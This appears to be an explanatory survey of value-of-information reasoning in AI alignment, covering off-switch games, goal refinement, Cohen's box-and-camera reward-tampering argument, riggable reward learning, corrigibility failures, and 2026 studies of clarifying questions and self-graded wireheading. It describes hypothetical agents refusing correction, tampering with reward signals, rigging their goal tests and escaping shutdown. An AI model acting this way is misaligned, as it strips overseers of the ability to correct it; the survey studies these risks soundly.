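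Whether Rob defers also depends on the kind of mistake Alice makes. Suppose she approved every hotel she would like but also half of those she wouldn't. Deferring would be worth 40.5 − 0.25 = 40.25, so the confident Rob would still ask. But if she rejected every bad hotel and also 2% of the good ones, deferring would be worth only 0.98 × 40.5 = 39.69, and Rob would book without asking. An agent that is confident in its plans will defer to a supervisor who approves too much, but not to one who is slightly too cautious.

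Neth lists reasons an agent might expect misleading answers. It may mishear people, or they may lie, deceive themselves or hide their preferences for strategic reasons. Designers could try to build an agent that ignored these possibilities, but it would do badly at any task that required an accurate understanding of people, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

Neth accepts that an agent with reasonable initial probabilities shouldn't defer to someone who is likely to be wrong, as in the toddler's case, but points out that the approach was supposed to spare designers from having to specify the right goal. If deference depends on the agent's initial beliefs about people's preferences, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which may be just as hard.

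Benavoli and colleagues look at a version in which the human can tell the robot more than yes or no. She first compares pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter, and the robot uses a standard machine-learning model to estimate her tastes. It can then make a new recipe, stay with the old one or let her decide. They show that the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility, and that she has no incentive to lie about her preferences. Their model assumes that the robot knows how error-prone she is, so it doesn't cover a robot that is wrong about this.

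### Hearing a verdict and being bound by it

Neth's confident Rob satisfies all the assumptions of Good's theorem, so it would never expect to lose by hearing Alice's answer for free. Yet it refuses to defer to her if she is wrong 2% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem because deferring isn't just receiving free information; it also takes away Rob's option to book the hotel after she says no.

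| Alice's error rate | Let her answer decide | Hear her answer, then choose |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 1% | 40.09 | 40.09 |
| 2% | 39.68 | 40 |
| 10% | 36.4 | 40 |

If the error rate were 2%, Rob would still think after a "no" that there was about a 16% chance that Alice would like the hotel. Booking would then be worth about 2.8, because she would gain an average of 45 if she liked it and lose only 5 if she didn't. Rob would therefore book whatever she said, so her answer would be worth nothing to Rob.

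With an error rate of 1%, a "no" would change Rob's mind, so Rob loses nothing by letting Alice decide. But Rob's uncertainty gives it a reason to listen to her and no further reason to give her control, because in this game it is willing to be bound by her answer only when it would have followed the answer anyway.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about its objective. If Rob could learn Alice's tastes from her past bookings, it could get the full 18 without asking her. They note that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

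One possible remedy is for the agent to treat control as something people value. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a special case of the assistance game by attaching a shutdown instruction to every act. The human can then have preferences about shutdown that don't depend on her preferences about the plan. In the hotel example, the remedy depends on Rob believing that Alice values having the last word. If he believed it was worth 1 to her, deferring at an error rate of 2% would be worth 40.68, and he would defer.

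Neth's other objection is that an AI system might not even value hearing the answer. It might follow a decision theory that permits information aversion, or doubt that it will update correctly. Exact conditionalisation is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case, so a real system could at best approximate it. (Such doubts could also make an agent prefer being bound, since it would then have no chance to misread the answer.)

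It is an open question how often these problems would stop an AI system from deferring. Neth argues that even one failure could be catastrophic if the act is irreversible, and uses Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that turns the sky permanently orange. An agent confident enough in this plan might carry it out without asking. The calculations support this concern, because the more confident an agent is, the less it expects to gain from asking, even if its confidence is misplaced.

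### The value of moral information

People can be unsure of their goals too. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) consider someone who is unsure which moral view is right and chooses the option with the highest expected "choice-worthiness", averaged over the views. Some philosophers have suggested that this makes further moral inquiry unnecessary for some questions. Vegetarianism, for example, seems permissible on every view, so a person could choose it without settling whether eating meat is wrong.

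MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that vegetarianism isn't safe on every moral view. Buying meat from well-treated animals leads farmers to raise more of them, and on some views it is good to bring fairly happy animals into existence. On those views, it may be wrong not to buy the meat. The right choice therefore depends on how plausible each view is, which moral inquiry is supposed to establish.

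The value of this inquiry can be calculated the same way as the value of asking Alice. Suppose a person gives 0.6 probability to the view that buying the meat is wrong and 0.4 to the view that refusing it is wrong, and that either wrong has a utility of −10. Refusing then has an expected utility of −4 and buying −6, so the person refuses. Learning which view is right would avoid the expected loss from refusing, so it would be worth 4. This figure is less reliable than the one for the hotel, because it requires a common scale for the two views and because nobody knows the error rate of a philosophical argument.

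### Working out one's own values

In these examples, the agent already has a list of possible goals and a clear set of options. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) studies an agent that hasn't yet worked out its options or values in detail. It proves that, under certain conditions, the agent can always expect to benefit from working them out before it acts.

They illustrate this with an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both want it. At first, the pair see only a choice between dividing it and fighting over it. After thinking more carefully, the arborist realises that she mainly wants the seeds, and the baker that he mainly wants the rind. They can divide the orange so that each gets the part they care about most.

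Formally, *refinement* splits an act A into two more specific acts, using a distinction that the agent hadn't considered. Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities the agent will assign to these acts after thinking about them, and let q be the probability it will then give to the act worth u₁ if it does A. The theorem has two main conditions. The *refinement reflection principle* requires the present utility of A to equal the average utility that the agent expects A to have after refinement:

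U(A) = E[q · u₁ + (1 − q) · u₂]

The other condition, *refinement uncertainty*, requires the agent to think that u₁ and u₂ might differ.

The proof is short. The larger of two different numbers is always greater than a weighted average of them, as long as both weights are positive. So if A is the agent's best present option,

E[max(u₁, u₂)] > E[q · u₁ + (1 − q) · u₂] = U(A)

After refinement, the agent can choose the better version of A instead of accepting a mixture of the two.

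For example, the launch agent values launching at 12 but hasn't considered whether to offer a money-back guarantee. If it launches without considering this, it is equally likely to offer a guarantee or not. It thinks there is an even chance that, on reflection, it will value both versions at 12. Otherwise, it will value launching without a guarantee at 40 and with one at −16, which average 12. After refinement, it can choose the version it values more, so it can expect 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 40 = 26, which makes refinement worth 14.

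Good's theorem shows only that free information doesn't lower expected utility, whereas refinement always has a positive expected value under these conditions because it gives the agent a new choice. The result is less striking if the agent could launch first and decide about the guarantee afterwards, since it would then lose little by acting before it had thought about it.

Refinement can also help an agent whose values conflict. Someone torn between honesty and compassion might discover a way of telling the truth that is kinder than staying silent, and would then not need to decide how to weigh the two values. London and Mohseni show that this can happen under mild conditions, but not that it usually will.

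If each refinement uses resources, the agent should continue until the next one is worth less than the resources it uses. London and Mohseni prove this assuming that each refinement is worth less than the one before. The assumption excludes distinctions that are useful only in combination, as the pair of weak tests was.

London and Mohseni conclude that agents should treat their utility functions as provisional. The theorem does not show that an AI system has reason to welcome a test of its goal, because the agent judges the refined options by its own values. London and Mohseni describe refinement as adding precision to commitments the agent already endorses. The proof would be the same if the agent had only found a more profitable way to launch.

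The reflection principle also prevents the agent from expecting its present values to be wrong in a particular direction. If the launch agent expected careful thought to lower the value of launching from 12 to −100, the principle would require it to value launching at −100 already. Its designers can still know that its values favour profit too much. A goal-checking experiment is meant to reveal this kind of error, but the agent can satisfy the reflection principle without ever discovering it.

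Refinement can even make the result worse for the designers. Suppose that, under the goal they intended, launching is worth −60 with a guarantee and −140 without one, because customers harmed by the product could not get their money back. If the agent launches without refining its options, the expected utility under the intended goal is −100. If it refines them, there is a 50% chance that it will see no difference between the two versions and pick one at random, and a 50% chance that it will launch without a guarantee. Refinement therefore raises expected utility from 12 to 26 under the agent's own goal but lowers it from −100 to −120 under the intended one.

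## Whether a test can reveal the goal the designers intended

An agent that wants to do what its designers intended can learn what that was only from signals such as rewards, ratings and orders. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently capable agent will want to test what its signal stands for, and that the test will lead it away from the designers' goal.

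### The box and the camera

Their argument is mainly about *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent receives a number called a reward after each act and learns to choose acts that bring more reward. Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. The designers point a camera at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

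The box removes the usual worry that designers can't measure what they want. But the agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well. Its reward could be the number on the box, which Cohen calls the *distal* model, or the number the camera records, which he calls the *proximal* model. The agent can find out which is right by holding a piece of paper showing a different number between the box and the camera.

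Suppose improving the world brings a reward of 0.8 per period under either hypothesis. Controlling what the camera sees brings 1 if reward follows the camera, but only 0.3 if reward follows the box.

| | Reward follows box | Reward follows camera | Expected reward at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the world | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Control the camera's view | 0.3 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Test, then choose | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |

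Without the test, the agent improves the world. The test is worth 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 per period. If it takes up one period in which the agent gets no value, it is worth running if more than eight periods follow.

The agent thinks the two results are equally likely, but anyone who knows how the equipment works can predict the result. The reward reaches the agent through the camera, so it will match the number on the paper. The agent will then control the camera's view and receive 1 in every period, while the box shows 0.3 instead of 0.8, a loss of 0.5 per period for the designers. Good's theorem still holds, and the agent does get more reward.

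The test with the paper shows what causes the reward, not what the designers meant by it. The reward would match the paper whether the designers wanted a better world or a high camera reading. An agent that understood cameras but was unsure of the designers' intentions would therefore learn nothing about those intentions from the test. But the agent in the thought experiment knows its goal only through its reward. Cohen and colleagues write that such an agent can "never disambiguate the message from the referent".

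Designers might try to teach the agent the difference by holding numbers on paper up to the camera during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as mistakes. The proximal model then becomes "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which fits the evidence just as well. Cohen thinks that enough such complications might stop the agent from considering the proximal model, but nobody has shown that this would work.

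### What the argument assumes

Cohen lists six assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
- It doesn't start out almost certain that the distal model is right.
- Experiments cost little compared with what the agent could gain from them.
- Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control over its reward.
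- It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

The assumption about the agent's starting beliefs fails for some systems. If the agent assigns the proximal model a probability of 0.001, the test is worth only 0.0002 per period, and a test that uses up one period is worthwhile only if more than 4,000 periods follow. Cohen thinks a chess program would never run the test, because "I get a reward for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that someone could tamper with. A system that does varied work in the world needs to know about computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

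The last two assumptions matter because people would switch off an agent they caught covering the camera. If being switched off reduced its reward to 0, controlling the camera would bring more expected reward than improving the world only if the agent had more than an 80% chance of avoiding shutdown. Cohen accepts that a system too weak to overpower people would have reason to behave. He doubts that other AI systems could guard a stronger one, because it could offer them the maximum reward for staying out of its way.

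Another objection is that trained systems needn't pursue reward at all. Alex Turner, among others, has argued that reward shapes a system during training, but that the system may never represent or want it. A breeder who always breeds from the dog that performs a trick best may end up with dogs that are good at the trick but have no interest in treats. Similarly, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but few people make that their aim.

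Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to work out what it should be doing as it goes along. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. That observation has a physical cause, so the agent can interfere with it, whether or not anyone calls it "reward". He also expects training to be more thorough than evolution, which has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, because training can include situations that have never occurred.

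This reply is convincing for agents that keep learning their goals from a signal. It is weaker for a system that receives no reward after training and keeps whatever goal it learned. Such a system might have no interest in the camera, but if it is sure of its goal, it has no reason to check that goal either.

### Designing agents that don't want to tamper

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau had already used a "delusion box" to study agents that can alter their own inputs. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish altering inputs from tampering with the *reward function*, the rule that turns observations into rewards, and ask which designs give an agent a reason to do either.

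In one of their examples, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in a goal area, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks over to the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function directly by stepping on certain squares.

| What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| The reward it will actually receive | Makes the function pay for both objects, then collects both |
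| Reward by its present function, allowing for later changes to its behaviour | Avoids the user |
| Reward by its present function, ignoring later changes to its behaviour | Neither avoids the user nor alters the function |
| Reward by the intended function, which it is unsure of | Visits the user as soon as possible, if it trusts the correction |

Only the last agent in the table values the goal check. Everitt and colleagues call its design *direct learning*. Under their assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the user's data is to make the data more informative about the intended goal. This could still be a problem, because the agent might forcefully interrogate the user to learn faster.

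Direct learning also leaves the designers with the difficult job of supplying the probabilities that describe how the user's answers depend on the intended reward. The agent can't learn these from experience because it never observes that reward. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* makes the related point that when reward depends on states the agent can't perceive, the learning problem is in general unsolvable, even if no mistake is irreversible.

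Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's proposal for the camera problem, which is to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the image. An agent that puts a piece of paper in front of the camera knows that it did so, so its beliefs about the box stay the same. But the reward function must read those beliefs correctly, or the agent can exploit the errors.

Each remedy Cohen discusses either breaks one of his assumptions or avoids maximising reward. An agent that cares about only the next eight periods won't find the test worth running. He suggests sealing such an agent in a room with a human operator and counting only the rewards it receives before the operator leaves. The operator can then tell everyone else what the agent said, but the agent's usefulness is limited to what one person can understand and carry out.

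A pessimistic agent judges each option by the least favourable model that it finds plausible. By this standard, improving the world is worth 0.8 and controlling the camera 0.3. Testing and then choosing is worth 0.8 minus the value lost by testing, so the agent declines to test. The same kind of caution looked like a defect in the earlier urn example, where it made an agent pay to stay ignorant, but here it keeps the agent working on the intended goal. An accident, such as someone walking in front of the camera, could still refute the distal model. Cohen's version guards against this by considering many models, some of which predict low reward for anything radically new.

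Cohen would prefer that developers built only systems that imitate people, since no person has ever taken over the world. *Quantilization* is a compromise in which the system imitates only the best of what a person might do, such as the top tenth. But an imitator that can't rule out some act no person would take might give it a probability of one in a million. If the designers then ask for performance at the one-in-a-trillion level, the system could take that act.

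An agent that infers goals from human behaviour still faces the ambiguity. It sees a record of what people did, and they might have acted to achieve their own aims or to produce that record. Cohen thinks an agent is somewhat more likely to dismiss the second explanation than to dismiss the camera hypothesis.

### When the intended goal is not among the candidates

An agent that does reason about intentions needs a list of goals its designers might have had. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study what happens if the list is wrong. In their setup, a human gives a robot an order at each step. The robot uses her orders to estimate how much she values various features of its actions, then decides whether to obey. If its model of her is accurate, it does at least as well as a robot that always obeys, and better if she sometimes gives the wrong order.

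Suppose the launch agent recognises only one feature, profit. It can launch for a profit of 12, hold back for 0, or scrap the product at a loss of 10. Its designers order it to hold back because the product would harm customers. Launching is best if they value profit, and scrapping the product is best if they dislike it. No preference about profit makes holding back the best choice, so the agent treats the order as a mistake and launches.

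In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that lacked a relevant feature obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but eventually did as well as robots with the right features. Giving an agent too many candidate features is therefore safer than giving it too few.

Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, checks whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to take the same action. If it often would not have, the robot's list of features is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when they weren't.

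*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) points out that the check relies on other parts of the robot working properly. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the assistance games described earlier.) Suppose a faulty robot can't tell a good act from a bad one and always performs the bad one. It will predict its orders perfectly, pass the check and then do the wrong thing indefinitely.

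Carey's main example has a safe act worth 1 to the human and a risky act worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on her preferences. There is a 10% chance that a programming error reverses a sign in the robot's reward function, which makes the risky act appear to be worth 2 or 54. A faulty robot takes the risky act whatever it learns about her preferences, so even a perfectly truthful answer is worth nothing to it. The error coincides with the −50 case 5% of the time. Even if every other case were worth 2, the average value to the human would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

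An off switch doesn't help if the faulty robot can decide whether to obey it. If the designers build in a shutdown that the robot can't refuse, the human can order the safe act and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But the problem returns if the robot can take a route on which nobody can shut it down. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that the robot has no incentive to remove, even if its goal is wrong. Carey thought such a system was feasible, but Carey and Everitt wrote in 2023 that no one had yet found an algorithm that gives a system a reason to accept correction across plausible toy examples.

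The *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes a debate over whether disobedience of this kind is desirable or a flaw. The answer depends on whether the robot's model is accurate. A robot with an accurate model should ignore a mistaken order, but shutdown exists partly for cases where the model is wrong.

Giving the intended goal too little weight is less serious than leaving it out. Suppose the launch agent gives the goal of protecting customers a probability of one in a million, and its designers' answers are right 99% of the time, with independent errors. Three answers in favour of protecting customers are enough to stop the launch, whereas no number of answers would stop it if the probability were zero. But an agent that starts at one in a million expects to gain less than 0.0001 from asking three times, so it will ask only if asking has almost no downside.

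The agent can also have the right goal on its list but misinterpret people's choices as evidence about it. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A common method of learning rewards assumes that choices reflect only the rewards people have already received, not those they expect later. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people look ahead, an agent using this method can mistake the value of a means for that of an end, even with unlimited data.

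A small mistake of this kind can make an agent do much worse. Suppose an agent waits an average of 50 steps for an opportunity, spends one step on an unpleasant task worth −1, and then one step enjoying a result worth 20. Each cycle brings 19 in an average of 52 steps, or about 0.37 per step. If the agent mistakenly thinks the task is worth 1, repeating it forever appears to bring 1 per step, compared with about 0.40 for the full cycle. The agent therefore never moves on to the result, and actually gets −1 per step.

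### When the agent can influence the answer

Even a good question can't reveal the intended goal if the agent can choose the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), by Stuart Armstrong and others, analyses agents that act while they are still learning their goal. It calls a learning process *riggable* if the agent can push the process towards a goal the agent prefers.

Suppose the launch agent will follow whichever goal its designers put on record, and it initially gives profit and protecting customers equal probability. Its profitable plan is worth 100 under the profit goal and 0 under the other. A safer plan is worth 20 under either goal. The agent can give up 5 units of value to ask a sales director which goal it should follow, and the director always answers "profit".

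| | Scored by the goal on record | Scored by what the designers intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ask honestly and follow the answer | 60 | 60 |
| Use the profitable plan without asking | 50 | 50 |
| Arrange the answer, then use the profitable plan | 95 | 45 |

An agent that cares about the goal on record gives up reward to arrange the test's answer. Whichever goal was right, it would have been better off by 5 if it had used the profitable plan without arranging the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* identifies this as a general danger of riggable learning. An agent may choose a policy that is certain to reduce its reward under every goal it is considering, because the policy also changes which goal is used to score the result.

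Honest evidence can't be rigged in this way, because the average of the agent's later probabilities must equal its present probability whatever it does. But a process can meet this condition and still let the agent influence its goal. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide the goal and covers the result, and the agent can turn the coin over without looking. The odds stay even, but turning the coin over changes which goal the agent gets. Armstrong and his co-authors call a process *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts outside the agent's control, such as what the designers already had in mind. By that standard, arranging the answer is worth 45 and asking honestly is worth 60, so the agent asks honestly.

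One way to build such a process is the direct learning described above. Another is to have the agent pursue the goal its designers would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as waiting quietly for instructions. Bribing the sales director then achieves nothing, because the agent wouldn't have offered the bribe under the harmless policy. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent can learn to predict this hypothetical goal from experience, so the designers don't have to specify how answers depend on intentions. But if the designers correct the agent only because of something it actually did, it may ignore the correction.

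### When there is nothing left to learn

Even if the agent has a complete list of goals and can't influence the answers, its reason to accept correction may run out. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. If an agent defers because its designers know something it doesn't, it would do even better to learn what they know and then act without them.

For example, suppose the launch agent has studied all its designers' records and gives profit a probability of 0.99. It already expects them to tell it to hold back and attributes this to excessive caution, so hearing the order won't change its mind. Launching is worth 0.99 × 12 − 0.01 × 100 = 10.88 to the agent, so it would give up to that much to avoid being stopped.

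Milli and colleagues similarly prove that as their robot's estimate of the human's preferences approaches the truth, the probability that it obeys her order approaches the probability that the order is the best one. If she is right 80% of the time, it ends up obeying about 80% of her orders. They regard this as an advantage, because the orders it refuses are mistakes.

That is a good answer if the agent has learned the right goal. But the proof assumes that the estimate approaches the truth, which can't happen if the agent's list leaves out something that matters. An agent that has settled on the wrong goal is the one that most needs correcting, and it will be just as ready to refuse.

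Extra candidate features and an initial period of obedience give designers more time to notice the error. Everitt and colleagues suggest a remedy that doesn't depend on the agent remaining uncertain. The agent learns about the intended goal but plans as if nobody will change the way it learns. It then has no reason to prevent such a change, so if the learning goes wrong, its designers can replace the learning rule with one that follows whatever reward function they supply. But the agent has no reason to help them notice the problem, and it may already have made the new goal impossible to achieve.

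### When a goal check works

The launch agent whose raters saw only the accounts can still correct its belief about what its designers intended. Five approvals had convinced it, at odds of 243 to 1, that they cared only about profit. Suppose the designers now show the raters customer complaints as well, and the raters approve a launch with probability 0.9 if profit is the intended goal and 0.1 if protecting customers matters more. Each disapproval divides the odds by nine. After two disapprovals the odds are 3 to 1, so launching has an expected value of 0.75 × 12 − 0.25 × 100 = −16, and the agent does not launch.

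This check works only if the agent wants what the designers intended. If it wanted approval for its own sake, it would try to hide the complaints. It must also have given the goal of protecting customers some probability from the start, and it must know roughly how the raters' answers depend on the intended goal. If it thought the complaints made the raters disapprove at random, it would ignore their disapproval. Finally, it must be unable to choose the raters or what they see, and the check must come before it does anything irreversible. If the designers aren't sure that all these conditions hold, they also need a way to stop the agent without its agreement.

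Even when these conditions hold, the agent may see little value in the check. It is already almost sure that the goal is profit, so it expects to gain only about 0.21 from the two extra ratings. If the designers meant the agent to protect customers, the same ratings have an 81% chance of preventing a loss of 100, so they are worth 81 to the designers. The designers should therefore arrange and pay for the check themselves instead of waiting for the agent to request it.

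## What AI systems do when their goal is unclear

When an instruction is ambiguous, current AI systems usually guess what the user wants and seldom ask even a small question, although asking would carry no penalty. Several experiments from 2026 measure this, but few compare a system's choices with those of an ideal Bayesian agent, which would update its probabilities after every answer and maximise expected utility.

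### Free questions

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, tested nine AI models on 74 web browser tasks, such as gathering information or booking a stay. Another language model played the users, rewriting each task in a particular user's words, sometimes leaving out requirements, and answering the models' questions. The models could ask up to five questions per task without losing points. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 23% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. The other seven models did so in 5% or fewer.

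On average, the models completed 69% of a task when they saw the original instruction, but only 44% when they saw a user's version. More questions might not have helped much, because even if asking carries no penalty, an answer helps only if the agent asks about the right thing and then uses what it learns. In about 60% of the runs that lost points, the model acted on what the user had mentioned and still got a requirement wrong. Only 24% of the 609 questions the models asked were about a requirement the user had left out. When Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask a question, that was not enough to recover the lost points.

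Older models also differed widely in how often they asked questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each ran 100 sessions on workplace tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its work, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. By then they may already have built on a wrong guess.

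A model that rarely asks clarifying questions may still be acting rationally. The answers might not change what it does, and it may have learned in training that users dislike interruptions.

A clarifying question also tests something much narrower than a final goal. An assistant that was certain its goal was to complete requests would still want to know which flight the user meant. How often a system asks therefore doesn't show whether it represents its goal as uncertain. It may ask often while treating its goal as settled, or rarely because it is overconfident about what the request means.

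### Questions at a price

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, penalized GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for each question they asked in two guessing games. Identifying one of 100 animals earned a reward of 1, and diagnosing one of 15 diseases from a patient's chat with a doctor earned 10. Models that were just told to ask when needed gave uneven results and did consistently worse than models using more structured methods.

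Dong and colleagues then made the models calculate each question's value by the standard formula, using the models' own estimates of the probabilities and the likely answers, and ask only if that value exceeded the price. The table compares Gemini's score with that of the best alternative, which Dong and colleagues picked for each price after trying a range of settings.

| Price per question | Explicit calculation | Best alternative |
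|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

At the highest price, the best alternative was to ask nothing. An ideal agent would average at least 0, since it could always stay silent. Gemini did worse because it bought questions that turned out to be worth less than they cost, probably because it overestimated their value. The method did respond to the stakes, though, and at a price of 0.05 it kept asking for longer about diseases than about animals.

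*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method, REVOIR, on ambiguous factual questions. A simulated user had one meaning in mind, and a perfect answer to that meaning scored 1. REVOIR penalized longer messages but not short ones, with a penalty of up to 1 for a message twice the allowed length. Models that simply reasoned before responding asked very few questions and answered less accurately than REVOIR. GPT-5.4-mini asked even fewer questions when it was set to reason for longer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think it used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer to whatever it had assumed the user meant.

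With the same model, methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR to reach similar accuracy. This fits the earlier point that an answer can carry information without affecting any decision. When the user could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions, while the other methods asked more. REVOIR asked fewer because giving an answer had become another way to get information.

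In a second test, a simulated household robot prepared meals for a user with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. Each question carried a penalty of 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, while a model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR scored about 6 points higher than a robot that always asked, but only when REVOIR had seen examples of other users' preferences. Without them, it roughly matched that robot while asking an eleventh as many questions.

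These results show that the models did not collect all the useful information they could have, but they do not show how far the models fell short of ideal. The upper benchmark in the question-answering test was a model that had been told the right answer, and even an ideal agent that had to ask might not match it.

### Buying information when the odds are known

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) set up a simpler problem in which they could calculate a good policy exactly. One of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The model can commit to a box, or first check whether a particular box contains the prize. Each check multiplies the final reward by a discount factor γ.

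Suppose the boxes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If γ is 0.8, committing at once is worth 0.5. If the model instead checks the most likely box, and then a second one if the first is empty, it will know where the prize is. This plan is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.72. If γ is 0.4, checking can't be worth more than 0.4, so the model should commit at once.

Ding and colleagues' rule is that the model should commit if the most likely box has a probability above γ, and otherwise check that box. They describe this rule as optimal, but an ideal agent could sometimes do somewhat better. For example, if each of three boxes has a probability of 1/3 and γ is 0.4, the rule requires a check, which is worth at most 0.4 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 0.27. Committing at once is worth 0.33.

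Qwen3-8B, a small language model, was tested on 100 of these problems, with and without being told the probabilities and with its step-by-step reasoning on or off.

| Condition | Matched the rule | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, no reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| No probabilities, reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
| Probabilities, reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
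| The rule itself | 100% | 0.649 |

The low scores without probabilities are partly unfair to the model, since the rule used information the model didn't have. The 94% score is more informative because it shows that even a small model can correctly judge whether information is worth getting when given the probabilities and room to reason. Whether the model does this on its own in ordinary use remains untested by this result.

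In a second experiment, the same model answered 1,000 trivia questions and could look up documents before answering. Doing so multiplied its reward by a factor γ, which was between 0.1 and 0.65. The model was right 22.6% of the time without documents and 57.8% of the time with them. For a typical question, looking up documents was therefore worthwhile only if γ was above 0.226/0.578, or about 0.39.

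Without reasoning, the model looked things up 97.7% of the time, regardless of the penalty for doing so, and earned an average reward of 0.244. With reasoning, it looked things up 61.4% of the time and earned 0.283, but it still responded only weakly to the penalty. With a better estimate of its own chance of being right, it earned slightly more, 0.293. Before Ding and colleagues corrected it, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. Since the model was so rarely right without help, most of that gap must have been overconfidence. A model that overestimates its chance of being right will assign little value to checking, much like the confident hotel-booking assistant.

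Training on the reward didn't reliably fix this. In a third task, the model had to read a data file in an unknown format, and could accept a penalty to test its guesses about the format before running its code. After reinforcement learning, it always ran a test first, however large the penalty for testing was relative to the penalty for running the code. An expected-utility maximiser might gather a lot of information or very little, depending on its beliefs, but it would change its policy if the relative penalties changed enough. The trained model seems to have learned a habit that worked well on average.

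Some agents keep searching even after judging that the results are useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), tool-using agents had success rates 6 to 13 percentage points lower than with the best fixed stopping policy, chosen in hindsight. Software that used the models' own judgements to decide when to stop searching raised average success for Claude Haiku 4.5 and four open models, but it needed three to five extra judgements per question. If each judgement had used as many resources as a search, telling the models their budget would have worked better.

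People misjudge the value of information too. In *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025), people assessing candidates bought an average of 2.3 pieces of information about each one. A Bayesian with the same options would always have bought at least three.

### Learning about the score instead of the goal

An AI system that seeks information may look for how it is scored rather than what people wanted. According to the box-and-camera argument, a capable agent that learns its goal from a reward signal would do this. Evidence from real systems is limited, and some of it concerns only the incentive to manipulate a score, not whether systems investigate how they are scored.

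*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) studies that incentive. *Wireheading* means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. Africa and Ting first prove that if an agent can always manipulate its reward to get the maximum of 1, and honest work earns at most r < 1, then manipulation earns at least 1 − r more. For example, if honest work earns at most 0.2, manipulation earns at least 0.8 more.

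They then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising news articles in one sentence. Training ran for 500 rounds under three conditions:

- In the control condition, an external score determined the reward.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward.
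- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

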